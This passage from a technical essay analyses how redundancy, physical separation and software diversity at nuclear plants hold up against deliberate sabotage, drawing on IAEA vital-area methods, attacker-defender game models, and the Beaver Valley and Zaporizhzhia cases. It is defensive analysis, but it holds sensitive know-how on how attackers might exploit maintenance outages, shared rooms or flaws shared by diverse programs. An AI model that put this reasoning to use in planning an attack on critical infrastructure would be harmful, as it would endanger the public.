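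Separating the trains may also change the intensity. Hausken and Levitin (2008) model a defender who divides a system into parallel elements, which may raise or lower the intensity. If the attacker has twice the defender's resources, an undivided system with an intensity of 2 is lost with probability 0.80. If dividing it in two lowers the intensity to 1, both halves are lost with probability 0.44. If the division instead raises the intensity to 3, perhaps because two sites are harder to guard than one, the probability of losing both is 0.79, almost the same as for the undivided system.

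A plant must also survive ordinary breakdowns. Levitin and Hausken's *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts* covers both attacks and accidents, including protections that work against both and others that work against only one. Considering accidents as well as attacks can reverse the choice between one train and two. In the table's last column, a second train raises the probability of loss in an attack from 0.75 to 0.86. But with a Qt of 0.01 and a β of 0.05, it lowers the probability of accidental loss from 0.01 to 0.00059. The second train is therefore worth having unless attacks account for more than about 8 percent of the occasions when the plant needs the system.

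Fences, guards and access controls add a layer of protection around all the trains. In the model in *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* (Levitin and Hausken, 2012), the attacker must first break through this shared layer and then destroy every parallel element. If the two sides are equally matched and each divides its resources evenly among the outer layer and two trains, the probability of total loss is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. If a single act inside the perimeter defeats both trains, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The outer layer halves the probability in both cases, so it remains useful where redundancy fails. In *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets*, Hausken (2014) found that the defender prefers two layers of protection and the attacker prefers one, under assumptions that include contest intensities no greater than one.

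### Attackers who count the cost

Redundancy may also discourage an attack. In Hausken's 2007 model, each side decides how much to spend by comparing the cost with what it stands to gain. With m = 1 and equal costs relative to the stakes, an attacker facing one train spends a quarter of the prize's value and wins half the time, so the expected gain is a quarter of that value. Against two trains, the attacker spends the same amount but wins only a quarter of the time, so the expected gain falls to zero, and a third train would make it negative.

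In such cases, Hausken's solution has the attacker stay away and the defender spend almost nothing. That is hard to accept as stable, because an almost undefended plant would tempt the attacker back. In the opposite case, when the defender's costs are double the attacker's and m is 2, the defender of a two-train system would be worse off fighting than giving up, so the model has the defender give up and the attacker take everything. A licensed plant owner cannot legally do that. If the owner kept spending the amount Hausken calculates before allowing for surrender, the attacker would disable both trains with probability 0.64.

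*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004), which lists nuclear sabotage among its possible applications, takes a different approach. In its model, defensive spending raises the cost of attacking a component but doesn't change the attack's chance of success. The cost could be the technical sophistication an attack needs, or the attackers' risk of capture. The defender tries to maximize the expected cost of the least costly attack plan, hoping to put it beyond the means of attackers whose resources are unknown. Attacks on different components succeed or fail independently.

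For parallel trains, this leads to the surprising advice that the defender should strengthen the stronger train first. Suppose an attack on either of two trains costs one unit and disables the strong train with probability 0.2 and the weak one with probability 0.8. An attacker who starts with the weak train will usually succeed and need a second attack, so the expected cost is 1.8. Starting with the strong train has an expected cost of only 1.2, because the attacker usually fails and can stop there. If the defender can add half a unit to the cost of attacking one train, adding it to the strong train raises the attacker's lowest expected cost to 1.7, while adding it to the weak train raises it to only 1.3.

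The defender's spending changes only the cost of the attack, so the probability of losing both trains stays at 0.16. The advice is therefore about deterrence and would not help against attackers who can afford the attack and intend to carry it out. Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that their model suits some computer attacks poorly because those cost the attacker almost nothing. The model also excludes systems that need, for example, two trains out of three. *A note on "optimal resource allocation for security in reliability systems"* (Ünlüyurt and Boros, 2009) later showed that one of the results for more complicated combinations of series and parallel parts was incorrect. The order of attack for a simple parallel system comes from older work on the cheapest way to test equipment.

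All these models can represent the attacker as cleverer than real attackers are. Bier, Cox and Azaiez point out that some game models assume players calculate more than real people do and have shared knowledge of each side's options and payoffs. A group that can attack only once can't learn good strategies by trial and error, as players in a repeated game may.

This exaggeration can be useful to a designer. Azaiez and Bier show that an attacker with perfect knowledge has the lowest expected cost, so a defence planned against such an attacker is cautious. Giving redundancy no credit is cautious in the same way, but it can mislead an owner choosing between a third separate train and a stronger fence. The third train would appear worthless, although in an even contest it would halve the probability of total loss, from 0.25 to 0.125.

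## Separate rooms, coordinated acts and vital areas

The number of separate actions an attacker must complete successfully depends largely on where the equipment is. One explosion can wreck pumps A and B if they share a room, but if they are at opposite ends of the plant, the attacker needs a second explosion and perhaps a second person. Both attacks fit the description "a single cause that defeats every train", but only the attack on the shared room looks like a common-cause failure.

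### One act or several

The shared room is the coupling factor for the explosion, as it would be for a steam leak that soaked both motors. Damage to the tank that feeds both pumps is closer to functional dependence, since neither pump breaks. In either case the link between the trains is part of the plant, so a designer can find it on the drawings and remove it.

Coordinated acts need no such link. For example, one person could damage pump A while another damages valve B on the far side of the site. The two components may differ in design, manufacturer, location and maintenance crew, so an analyst looking for coupling factors would find none. The attackers' plan connects the two failures. Separating or diversifying the trains cannot rule this attack out, though it can force the attackers to use more people, time or skill.

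The IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) discusses events that safety analysts exclude as too improbable. It notes that an explosion or several coordinated acts might disable all trains at once. It adds that two initiating events treated as independent in a safety analysis may not be independent under attack, because the same attack can trigger both. US rules also assume coordination. The design basis threat, quoted in the National Academies' *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, includes several groups that enter at several points and know enough to identify the equipment or locations they need. A US plant therefore cannot assume that attackers will reach only one of two separate rooms.

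### Replacing components with places

The list of equipment that a nuclear plant needs for a safe shutdown runs to a few hundred items, too many to guard one by one. Security planners guard areas instead, and *vital area identification* is the method by which they choose them. In the IAEA's version it goes roughly as follows:

1. List the initiating events that an attacker could cause, including those that the PRA leaves out as too unlikely.
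2. Build a fault tree for a serious release. Each initiating event appears either alone, if no system could cope with it, or together with the loss of the systems that would.
3. Replace every basic event with the area or areas from which someone could cause it, and walk through the plant to check.
4. Solve the tree for the minimal combinations of areas.
5. Find the smallest sets of areas that include at least one area from every combination. Each is a candidate set of vital areas.
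6. Choose among the candidates by their effect on safety and operations, the difficulty and cost of protecting them, and how well the protection would work. Then test the choice against the design basis threat.

The Los Alamos engineers' example of the saboteur and the unheated house shows what steps 3 to 5 accomplish. The fifteen pairs of actions that would stop both the furnace and the stove involve nine different combinations of places. One is the living room alone, and another is the yard alone, where the saboteur can shut off the gas and cover the flue. The other seven all include the living room or the yard, so they aren't minimal. An owner who keeps the saboteur out of the living room and the yard blocks all fifteen pairs and can leave the utility room unlocked, even though the furnace is in it.

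During the plant reviews of the late 1970s, the NRC distinguished two types of vital area. A saboteur could cause a release by acting in a single Type 1 area, such as the reactor containment building, but would have to damage equipment in more than one Type 2 area to do the same. The operators' dispute over which cooling system needed the strictest protection was about whether the auxiliary feedwater pumps were in Type 1 areas.

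A real plant's tree had thousands of event paths and could stretch to more than thirty feet on paper. The engineers solved it with a Sandia computer program that discarded combinations needing action in too many places. A PRA also discards cut sets, but it does so because they are improbable. Discarding them by number of places gives redundancy some credit after all, because the program drops the combinations that would disable a function spread over enough rooms.

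### A worked example with seven areas

The IAEA works through a fictitious plant in which two initiating events could lead to a release. An attacker can cause event 1 from area 8 and event 2 from area 9. System 1 copes with event 1 using either of two trains:

- Train 1 has one component in area 1 and one in area 2.
- Train 2 has both of its components in area 2.

System 2 copes with event 2 using either train 3 alone or trains 4 and 5 together:

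- Train 3 is entirely in area 3.
- Train 4 has one component in area 5 and one in area 6.
- Train 5 is entirely in area 6.

Losing any component disables its train. Solving the tree gives three minimal combinations of areas: 2 and 8; 3, 5 and 9; and 3, 6 and 9. Area 1 is in none of them because an attacker has to enter area 2 to disable train 2, and can disable train 1 from there. System 1's two trains therefore act as a single train against an attacker.

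Six sets of areas include at least one from each combination: 2 and 3; 2 and 9; 3 and 8; 8 and 9; 2, 5 and 6; and 5, 6 and 8. (The guidance prints the last of these twice and omits 2, 5 and 6.) An attacker who can't enter any area in the chosen set can't complete any combination. The owner can therefore choose the set that interferes least with running the plant.

### What becomes of random failures and common-cause events

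Every basic event in that example is a deliberate act, so the tree contains no random equipment failures or common-cause events. Sandia's method and several from South Korean researchers also start from the plant's PRA, which contains many events of both kinds. An analyst who converts a PRA into a sabotage tree must therefore decide how to treat them.

Removing the common-cause events makes sense because each stands for shared causes that nobody has modelled separately, and those causes have no particular location to put in the tree. Boolean algebra also makes the events unnecessary. If both pumps are in room R, losing them requires access to "R and R", which reduces to R. In effect, β is one for components in the same area and zero for components in different areas. Seismic analysts use a similar all-or-nothing rule for identical equipment, but in the sabotage tree the rule describes where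 an attacker can reach and assigns no probabilities.

Removing random failures is riskier. The IAEA points out that equipment may be out of service during an attack, by chance or for repair. Once an attacker has wrecked pump A, the chance that pump B is already down is B's total unavailability, 0.01 in the running example. β does not affect this chance, because deliberate damage to A is no evidence about the condition of B. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can turn the chance into a certainty by striking while B is out for repair.

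If train 3 of the fictitious plant is under repair, system 2 needs both train 4 and train 5, and the minimal combinations become areas 2 and 8, areas 5 and 9, and areas 6 and 9. An owner who had chosen to protect areas 2 and 3 is now guarding a room whose equipment is already out of service, while areas 5 and 9 are unprotected. When each of the five trains is taken out in turn, only one of the six candidate sets, areas 8 and 9, still protects the plant in every case. The attacker would start the accident from those two areas, and neither contains a safety train.

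However, that set may not be available. The IAEA tells analysts to assume that off-site power is already lost, since an attacker can cut it in many ways without entering the plant. The National Academies similarly note that an attacker can damage substations at little personal risk and without meeting the plant's guards. If event 1 were a loss of off-site power, guarding area 8 would achieve nothing. Area 2 would become a Type 1 area, and the owner would have to protect areas 1, 2 and 9 to be covered during any single outage.

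### Two pumps in one room or two

In a simple example, two identical pumps each have a total failure probability of 0.01, and either can do the job. They start out in one room, with the worst grade for separation on Humphreys' checklist, which adds 0.048 to β. If the other seven items add 0.032, β is 0.080. Moving one pump to a distant room, with the best grade for separation, reduces β to 0.032. The probability that both pumps are out of action by accident then falls by slightly more than half, from 0.00088 to 0.00041.

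On the attacker's map, the combination "room 1" becomes "room 1 and room 2". That sounds like a larger improvement than a halving, but it depends on what the owner does with the second room. By the logic of minimal sets, protecting either room is enough. Suppose that barriers and guards defeat nine in ten attempts to get into a protected room, and that anyone who gets into a room disables the pump or pumps there. An attacker who has set out to disable both pumps then succeeds, with or without help from a chance breakdown, as follows:

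| Arrangement | Probability that both pumps are lost |
|---|---|
| One room, protected | 0.101 |
| Two rooms, only one protected | 0.109 |
| Two rooms, both protected, barriers fail independently | 0.012 |
| Two rooms, both protected, whatever defeats one barrier defeats the other | 0.100 |

With only one of the two rooms protected, separation makes matters slightly worse. The attacker can always take the unprotected pump, and the plant then depends on a single pump that is down 1 percent of the time. When the pumps shared a room, the same barrier protected both. With both rooms protected, separation cuts the probability more than eightfold if the barriers are independent and hardly at all if they are not. So the same change of layout roughly halves the accident figure, while its effect on the attack ranges from slightly harmful to very good. No value of β for the pumps tells an analyst which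 of these applies. (The figures for the barriers are invented.)

The IAEA's advice to designers fits the third row. It suggests placing redundant and diverse safety equipment in different vital areas so that each train has its own protection. This goes beyond the minimal sets in the IAEA's own procedure.

### Protecting more than one area in each combination

*Top event prevention analysis* turns this into a calculation. The analyst picks a level, *n*, and looks for the smallest sets of events that contain at least *n* members of every minimal cut set. Candidate vital area sets are level 1, because they include at least one area from each combination. At level 2, an attacker would have to break into at least two protected areas for any combination.

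For the fictitious plant, the smallest level 2 set is areas {2, 3, 8, 9}. Two larger sets also qualify, {2, 3, 5, 6, 8} and {2, 5, 6, 8, 9}. Going from level 1 to level 2 raises the minimum number of areas to protect from two to four. If each barrier independently stopped nine in ten attempts, an attacker's chance of completing a given combination would fall from at most 0.1 to at most 0.01.

A combination that consists of a single area cannot reach level 2. If the attacker can count on off-site power being lost, area 2 alone is such a combination, and the only remedy is to move equipment. If train 1's component were moved from area 2 into area 1, the combination would consist of areas 1 and 2. The owner could then protect both areas, adding a second layer that a stronger door on area 2 could not provide.

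Protection can reduce safety as well as cost money. The IAEA warns that an overly conservative choice of vital areas can interfere with operations and emergency response. For example, a locked door that slows an attacker also slows an operator going to start a pump by hand. The guidance recommends keeping equipment that has no safety role out of vital areas, so that far fewer staff need to enter them.

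### Minutes instead of rooms

A list of area combinations doesn't show how long an attack would take. Sandia's EASI method takes that time into account, along with unreliable alarms and communications. In its example, replacing a 4-minute door with a 16-minute one raised the chance of interruption from 5 percent to nearly 90, because the extra delay raised the attackers' time from well below the guards' 12-minute response time to above it. If the alarms always work and the difference between the attackers' time and the guards' time follows a bell curve, these two results imply a standard deviation of about 4 minutes. On that curve, a 10-minute door would give roughly a 40 percent chance of interruption, and a 28-minute door practically 100 percent. The first 12 minutes of extra delay therefore add about 85 percentage points, and the next 12 add only about ten. If the alarms missed one intrusion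 in ten, no door could raise the chance above 90 percent.

A second room can provide the same delay against a single team, but if two teams attack the two rooms at once, each team still faces a 4-minute door. The guards save a pump if they stop either team, which happens about 10 percent of the time if their chances against the two are independent.

### A Japanese test of design changes

*Security by facility design for sabotage protection* (2017), a study supported by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, applies vital area identification to a pressurized-water reactor that loses off-site power and then its emergency generators. It adds five design changes from a list of 27 dating from the early 1980s. Most of the five let operators use existing equipment in a new way. For example, one connects the safety injection pumps to the steam generators, and another allows a diesel generator to start without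 any other electrical supply.

They replaced equipment with areas, solved for the combinations that would lead to core damage, and multiplied three numbers to score each element's vulnerability. The first number, accessibility, ran from 0.1 inside the containment to 0.9 outdoors. The second was 0.9 for equipment spread along pipes and cables and 0.5 for compact equipment. The third, from 0.1 to 0.9, represented the chance that attackers still on the site would keep operators from limiting the damage. A compact outdoor power source with a high risk of such interference would score 0.405, and a compact item in the reactor building with a low risk would score 0.015.

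Without the design changes, some of the most vulnerable combinations had only one or two elements. The changes increased the number of combinations, but the added ones had very low vulnerability, and the total risk fell for combinations of one, two and three elements.

The method partly determines the direction of this result. Its risk formula multiplies the elements' probabilities, so any change that forces the attacker to disable one more element lowers the calculated risk, just as multiplying pump failure probabilities makes every extra pump look valuable. But attackers whose plan works on the first element may well succeed on the next. The scores are also assumptions, which the researchers call preliminary, and the study does not estimate how often anyone would attack. The researchers add that Boolean methods cannot handle the timing of an attack and the response to it.

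Its more useful finding is that outdoor equipment made up a major part of the most vulnerable combinations, which led the researchers to prefer built-in measures to outdoor emergency equipment. Portable equipment is flexible in an accident, but someone has to bring it into place and connect it, possibly while attackers are still on the site. The IAEA gives mobile equipment no credit until staff have installed and started it.

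After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's regulators legally required plants to have a back-up facility more than 100 meters from the reactor building, with its own power supply, pumps, water and control room. The facility is meant to survive an aircraft attack, in which a single act can damage a wide area, so distance matters more than barriers between rooms. The same distance would be only a modest obstacle to two groups on foot. The IAEA recommends a separate analysis for attacks from outside the fence, because identifying the rooms an attacker would need to enter is of little help against those attacks.

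### Missing locks at Beaver Valley

The three auxiliary feedwater pumps whose valves were missing their locks and chains were at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. Another valve, on a suction line, was also missing its lock and chain, and the operators could not find any of the locks or chains. Duquesne Light, the plant's owner, isolated the vital areas and tightened security, and the FBI's Pittsburgh office began looking for a culprit.

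If someone was preparing sabotage, they did it through a series of small acts on separate trains, and counting rooms would have overstated the difficulty. A person allowed into every pump room can visit all of them on one round without breaking through a barrier, so EASI's door delays hardly apply.

A maintenance crew that took off the locks for a job and mislaid them could have left the same evidence. An analyst would then blame a shared procedure, and might have recorded a common-cause failure if the valves had been closed. Because the valves were open, there was no failure under either explanation, and a database of failures would not include the incident. Yet it may be as close as an American plant has come to showing how one person could reach every train.

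### Power lines at Zaporizhzhia

Before the war, the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine had ten high-voltage lines, four at 750 kilovolts and six at 330, according to the IAEA's *Update 252* (2024). By late 2026 it had only one. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) reports that the plant lost its main 750-kilovolt line on 24 March. The remaining 330-kilovolt line failed on 25 November. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), this was the 28th time since February 2022 that the plant had to rely on its diesel generators. That is about six times a year. Power returned on the evening of 5 December, according to a statement by the plant's Russian-controlled management in New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

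The IAEA's accounts of the causes vary:

- In the eighth loss, in 2023, a fault on the external grid cut the back-up line, and the main line followed about five hours later, as NEI Magazine reported from the agency's update.
- In a loss in 2025, the cause was not immediately known but the outage coincided with air raid alarms, according to the IAEA's *Update 300* (2025).
- In the twelfth, on 13 December 2025, both remaining lines disconnected after widespread military activity disrupted the national grid, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*.
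- In the 21st, on 3 July 2026, the agency's team at the site said that military activity had triggered the lines' electrical protection, as Xinhua's *IAEA warns of fragile nuclear safety after latest power loss* (2026) reported.
- For the 28th, the agency said only that military activity was reportedly the cause.

The term "military activity" does not specify who was responsible or whether anyone meant to cut off the plant, so the case is much better evidence about war as a shared cause of failure than about sabotage.

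The plant's ten power lines gave it less than tenfold protection, and only some of the losses resemble a single shock. In December 2025 one disturbance took out both remaining lines. More often, the other lines were already out when the last one failed. An ordinary risk assessment assumes that crews repair a broken line fairly soon, but the main line had been out for eight months when the last one failed in November. The fighting that damages lines also keeps repair crews away from them. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) describes the truce that the IAEA had to broker before repairs could begin. A β for the lines would account for failures that share a cause, but not for the repairs that the same cause prevents.

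The diesel generators are a different kind of power source and stand inside the plant, and they have kept it powered through the outages. There are 19, of which four were on standby in November and started automatically. But they all need diesel, so the spare generators would be of no use if it ran out. The operators soon shut down two of the four and suspended the site's heating to save fuel, which left enough for more than ten days, by the IAEA's estimate. An outage that ended in September had lasted 18 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The plant reported a delivery of 100 tonnes of diesel on 1 December, apparently its first since March. All six reactors were in cold shutdown, so the operators could also save fuel by running the pumps that remove heat from the reactors only from time to time. A plant that had just been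 running at full power could not have done this.

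## Identical and diverse digital channels under attack

Physical separation, such as a wall or a hundred meters of open ground, makes it harder for one person to wreck two pumps, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in a program that runs in every safety channel. Someone who found the mistake might be able to defeat all the channels with one act, wherever the cabinets stand. Of all attacks on redundant equipment, this comes closest to a single cause that defeats every train at once.

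### The same mistake in every channel

The operating US plants began with analog instruments and controls, which are increasingly obsolete and costly to maintain, according to *Risks of Cyber Attacks Against DI&C Systems* (2020). Engineers assumed that any shared cause of failure in analog channels would be slow, such as corrosion or premature wear, as the IAEA explains in *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009). Slow damage gives crews some time, because if four relays corrode at slightly different rates, a monthly test may well catch the first bad one before the fourth fails.

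Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present in every channel from installation and does no harm until particular conditions expose it. According to the IAEA, a common-cause failure of this kind requires both a fault that exists in several components and an event that triggers it in all of them before anyone can make repairs. Redundant channels easily meet both requirements because they run the same program and measure the same reactor, so a combination of signals that causes one channel to fail will usually reach the others within moments. Testing finds such a fault only if the tests include the sequence of signals that exposes it. Testing may not help at all if the specification is wrong, because the program can then work exactly as intended.

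Records of pump and diesel generator failures are of little use for estimating failures like these. An alpha factor for diesels reflects how often wear, dirt and maintenance errors affect more than one machine. How often a program fails depends on how often the plant produces the triggering conditions, and how many channels fail together depends on how similar their inputs are.

Using hardware rather than software figures can change an estimate tenfold. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021) assessed an automatic shutdown system with four divisions and estimated a probability of 0.0000085 that software would disable one type of processor in all four. Their figures imply that such failures make up 4.5 percent of a processor's total software failure probability, the same fraction that Shorthill's team later used for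 hardware. Applying that team's software score to almost the same total gives about 0.00008.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that shared software failures hardly affected the shutdown system, whose overall failure probability they estimated at 0.0000013. Since this is lower than their figure for losing all the processors that run the shared software, their model must include a way to shut down the reactor without them. An attacker who found a flaw in that software would also have to defeat this other means of shutdown.

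### Why independently written programs fail together

The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write a different program for each channel, which is called *N-version programming*. If each of two programs fails on one demand in a thousand, both will fail on one in a million only if their failures are independent.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why this does not follow. They imagined a large population of programmers who might have written the program. A demand x is one set of inputs the program has to handle, and θ(x) is the proportion of those programmers whose version would get it wrong. Eckhardt and Lee called θ(x) an intensity, but later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describes it as the demand's difficulty.

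Suppose a plant owner picks two programmers at random. For a given demand, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The plant does not know which demand will come next, so the overall probability is an average over the random demand X:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

Here E means the average and Var the variance. The squared average is what the probability would be if failures were independent. A variance cannot be negative, so the true probability is at least that high, and it equals the squared average only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. As in the seismic analysts' method for partial dependence, the dependence comes from averaging over a shared influence.

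Suppose 99 percent of a plant's demands are routine and no programmer gets them wrong, while the other 1 percent are unusual and one programmer in ten gets them wrong. Each program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Both fail on the same demand only if it is unusual and both programmers got it wrong, which has probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. That is a hundred times the 0.000001 found by treating the failures as independent and multiplying 0.001 by 0.001. If the first program fails, the demand must be unusual, so the chance that the second fails too is one in ten.

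Two different programs are still ten times less likely to fail together than two copies of one program, which would do so with probability 0.001. But the advantage can disappear if the system takes a majority vote. If a fraction θ of programmers would get a demand wrong, a vote among three programs gives the wrong answer with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. When θ is 0.6, the vote fails 65 percent of the time with three programs and 68 percent with five.

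### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Experiments are needed to find out how much demands vary in difficulty. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program examined simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

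Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared a program's 241 results with those of a heavily tested reference version and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs rarely failed. Six never did, the worst failed in slightly less than 1 percent of tests, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed.

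About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for instance, a program can pick one point and measure the angle it forms with the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Programs from different universities also shared mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them too.

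Diversity nonetheless greatly reduced the failure rate. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three voting programs, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

### What the critics disputed

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They dismissed the experiment as a classroom exercise with a casual programming process, a small problem and inadequate testing. They also cited their own study, in which six teams wrote the same program in six languages. Of the 82 faults those teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

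Knight and Leveson point out that this study counted identical faults and did not test whether programs failed on the same inputs. The two measures can differ widely, because unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs may both cause failures on the same difficult input. Knight and Leveson add that the study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

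Knight and Leveson's best evidence against their critics is a NASA experiment reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, that team ran 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The critics seem to have been wrong on this narrow point. But the experiments involved students and short programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Failures in two professionally written reactor programs could be much more or much less dependent.

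More thorough testing would not necessarily reduce the correlation between failures in diverse programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing removes faults found in only one program more easily than the subtle ones that several programmers share. If so, testing makes each program more reliable but the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

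Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that diverse programs fail independently when those programs must be as reliable as life-critical systems require. An engineer would have to run about a million realistic tests to see one joint failure that occurs once in a million demands, and many more to be confident that the rate is lower.

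One of the critics' objections matters more for nuclear safety than for the statistics. If two programs fail in different ways, their outputs disagree, and the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a program that gives no usable result when it should has failed. Who is right depends on the application. Two of Knight and Leveson's own examples favor the critics, because engineers had found something safe for the system to do when the programs disagreed. Swedish railway signals turned red, and the system controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 disconnected and left the crew to land without it.

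### When an attacker chooses the input

In Eckhardt and Lee's model the plant receives demands at random. An attacker who can choose the demand would pick the most difficult one, so the average E[θ(X)²] becomes the maximum of θ(x)². In the example with two kinds of demand, the attacker always sends an unusual one:

| Two channels with | Both fail on a random demand | Both fail on the demand an attacker picks |
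|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Independently written programs | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Independently written programs, all demands equally difficult | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The choice makes the attack a hundred times more effective in the first two rows. It makes no difference in the last row, so the attacker exploits the variation in difficulty.

These figures assume an attacker who knows which demands programmers tend to get wrong but has not seen the two programs. An attacker with copies of both does not have to rely on averages across hypothetical programmers and can look for a single demand that defeats this particular pair. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unusual demand, each with a difficulty of 0.1, and programmers' mistakes on one kind are unrelated to mistakes on the others. The chance that at least one kind defeats both programs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent,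 compared with practically 100 percent for two copies of a single program.

Knight and Leveson's published counts allow a rough check on real programs. They list how often each of the nine Virginia programs failed on the same input as each of the eighteen from Irvine, which makes 162 pairs. In 36 of those pairs, at least one of the million inputs defeated both programs. Among the 27 programs taken singly, 21 failed at least once. An attacker who could try all million inputs on copies of the programs, and then use the best one, would do as follows:

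| Two channels with | Both fail on a random input | Some input in the million defeats both |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one program | 0.0007 | 78% |
| One program from each university | 0.000011 | 22% |

Using a different program in the second channel reduced joint failures more than sixtyfold on random inputs, but it reduced an attacker's chances only by a factor of three and a half when the attacker could choose the input. The attacker would still have failed against 126 of the 162 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that redundancy deserves no credit. The 22 percent success rate against the pairs is probably an underestimate, because a directed search might have found inputs that the random tests missed.

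The comparison also assumes that the attacker can deliver the chosen input. A reactor's protection channels mainly receive measurements of temperature, pressure and neutron flux. To produce an unusual combination of these, an attacker would have to bring the plant into the right state or tamper with the signals on their way to the channels. If the channels have separate sensors, the tampering has to succeed several times. The maintenance connection through which engineers load new programs is an easier target, and an attacker who uses it may not need to exploit a programming mistake.

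### Diversity against different kinds of attack

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, address the common objection that someone who can defeat one system will have no trouble defeating two copies. Their answer is that it depends on the attack. They use the example of the Internet's thirteen root name servers, any one of which was meant to be able to keep the service running:

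- To damage all thirteen buildings, attackers need almost thirteen times the effort of damaging one.
- If each server has its own well-chosen password, guessing them all also takes thirteen times the work.
- If the attackers find a defect that opens all the servers, the last twelve take almost no extra effort.
- If corrupting one server can spoil the data of the others, extra servers make the system easier to defeat, because the attackers can pick the weakest.

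They use a similar argument to defend applying probability to deliberate acts. An attacker knows what the attack is meant to do but not whether the system will resist it, and the owner does not know when or how the attack will come. Calling an attack "deliberate" describes its mechanism, as calling a software fault "systematic" does, and in both cases the owner still faces an uncertain series of events. They acknowledge one difference, which is that intruders who discover a hole may use it intensively until someone closes it, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to what follows a discovery.

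Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make redundant systems differ. In separation, designers keep the development teams apart and hope for different mistakes. In forced diversity, they require different algorithms or components. In tailored diversity, they choose each system to be strong where the other is weak. Separation can at best make failures independent, while the other two can in principle do better than independence.

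Their mathematics extends Eckhardt and Lee's to two systems with different weaknesses. They apply it to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. If detector A misses attack x with probability θA(x) and detector B misses it with probability θB(x), then for a random attack

P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

QA and QB are the average probabilities that detectors A and B, respectively, miss an attack. The covariance, cov, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks that the other misses.

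Suppose two types of attack are equally common. Detector A misses 1 percent of type 1 and 50 percent of type 2, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses 25.5 percent of all attacks. If two detectors with that miss rate failed independently, both would miss the same attack 6.5 percent of the time.

| Pair of detectors | Both miss a random attack | Both miss the type an attacker picks |
|---|---|---|
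| Two like A | 12.5% | 25% |
| A and B | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Tailored diversity lowers the attacker's average chance of success here and also makes that chance equally low for both types, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

The average can hide a serious gap, though. If a third type of attack made up one attack in a thousand and both detectors always missed it, the chance that A and B both miss a random attack would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, but an attacker who knew about the gap would always get through. The covariance would still be negative, so the pair would still look good to its owner. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, and note that attackers control the mix of types. For an owner who fears a capable attacker, the figure to reduce is the highest value of θA(x)θB(x), which may belong to a type of attack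 that nobody has thought to test.

Safety channels fit this scheme less well than detectors do, because designers rarely know which mistakes a program will contain. Littlewood and Strigini say developers of multiple versions seldom try to tailor them to particular faults. Forced diversity is a more realistic aim. For example, one system might trip the reactor on high temperature and another on high pressure, so that their inputs differ as well as their programs.

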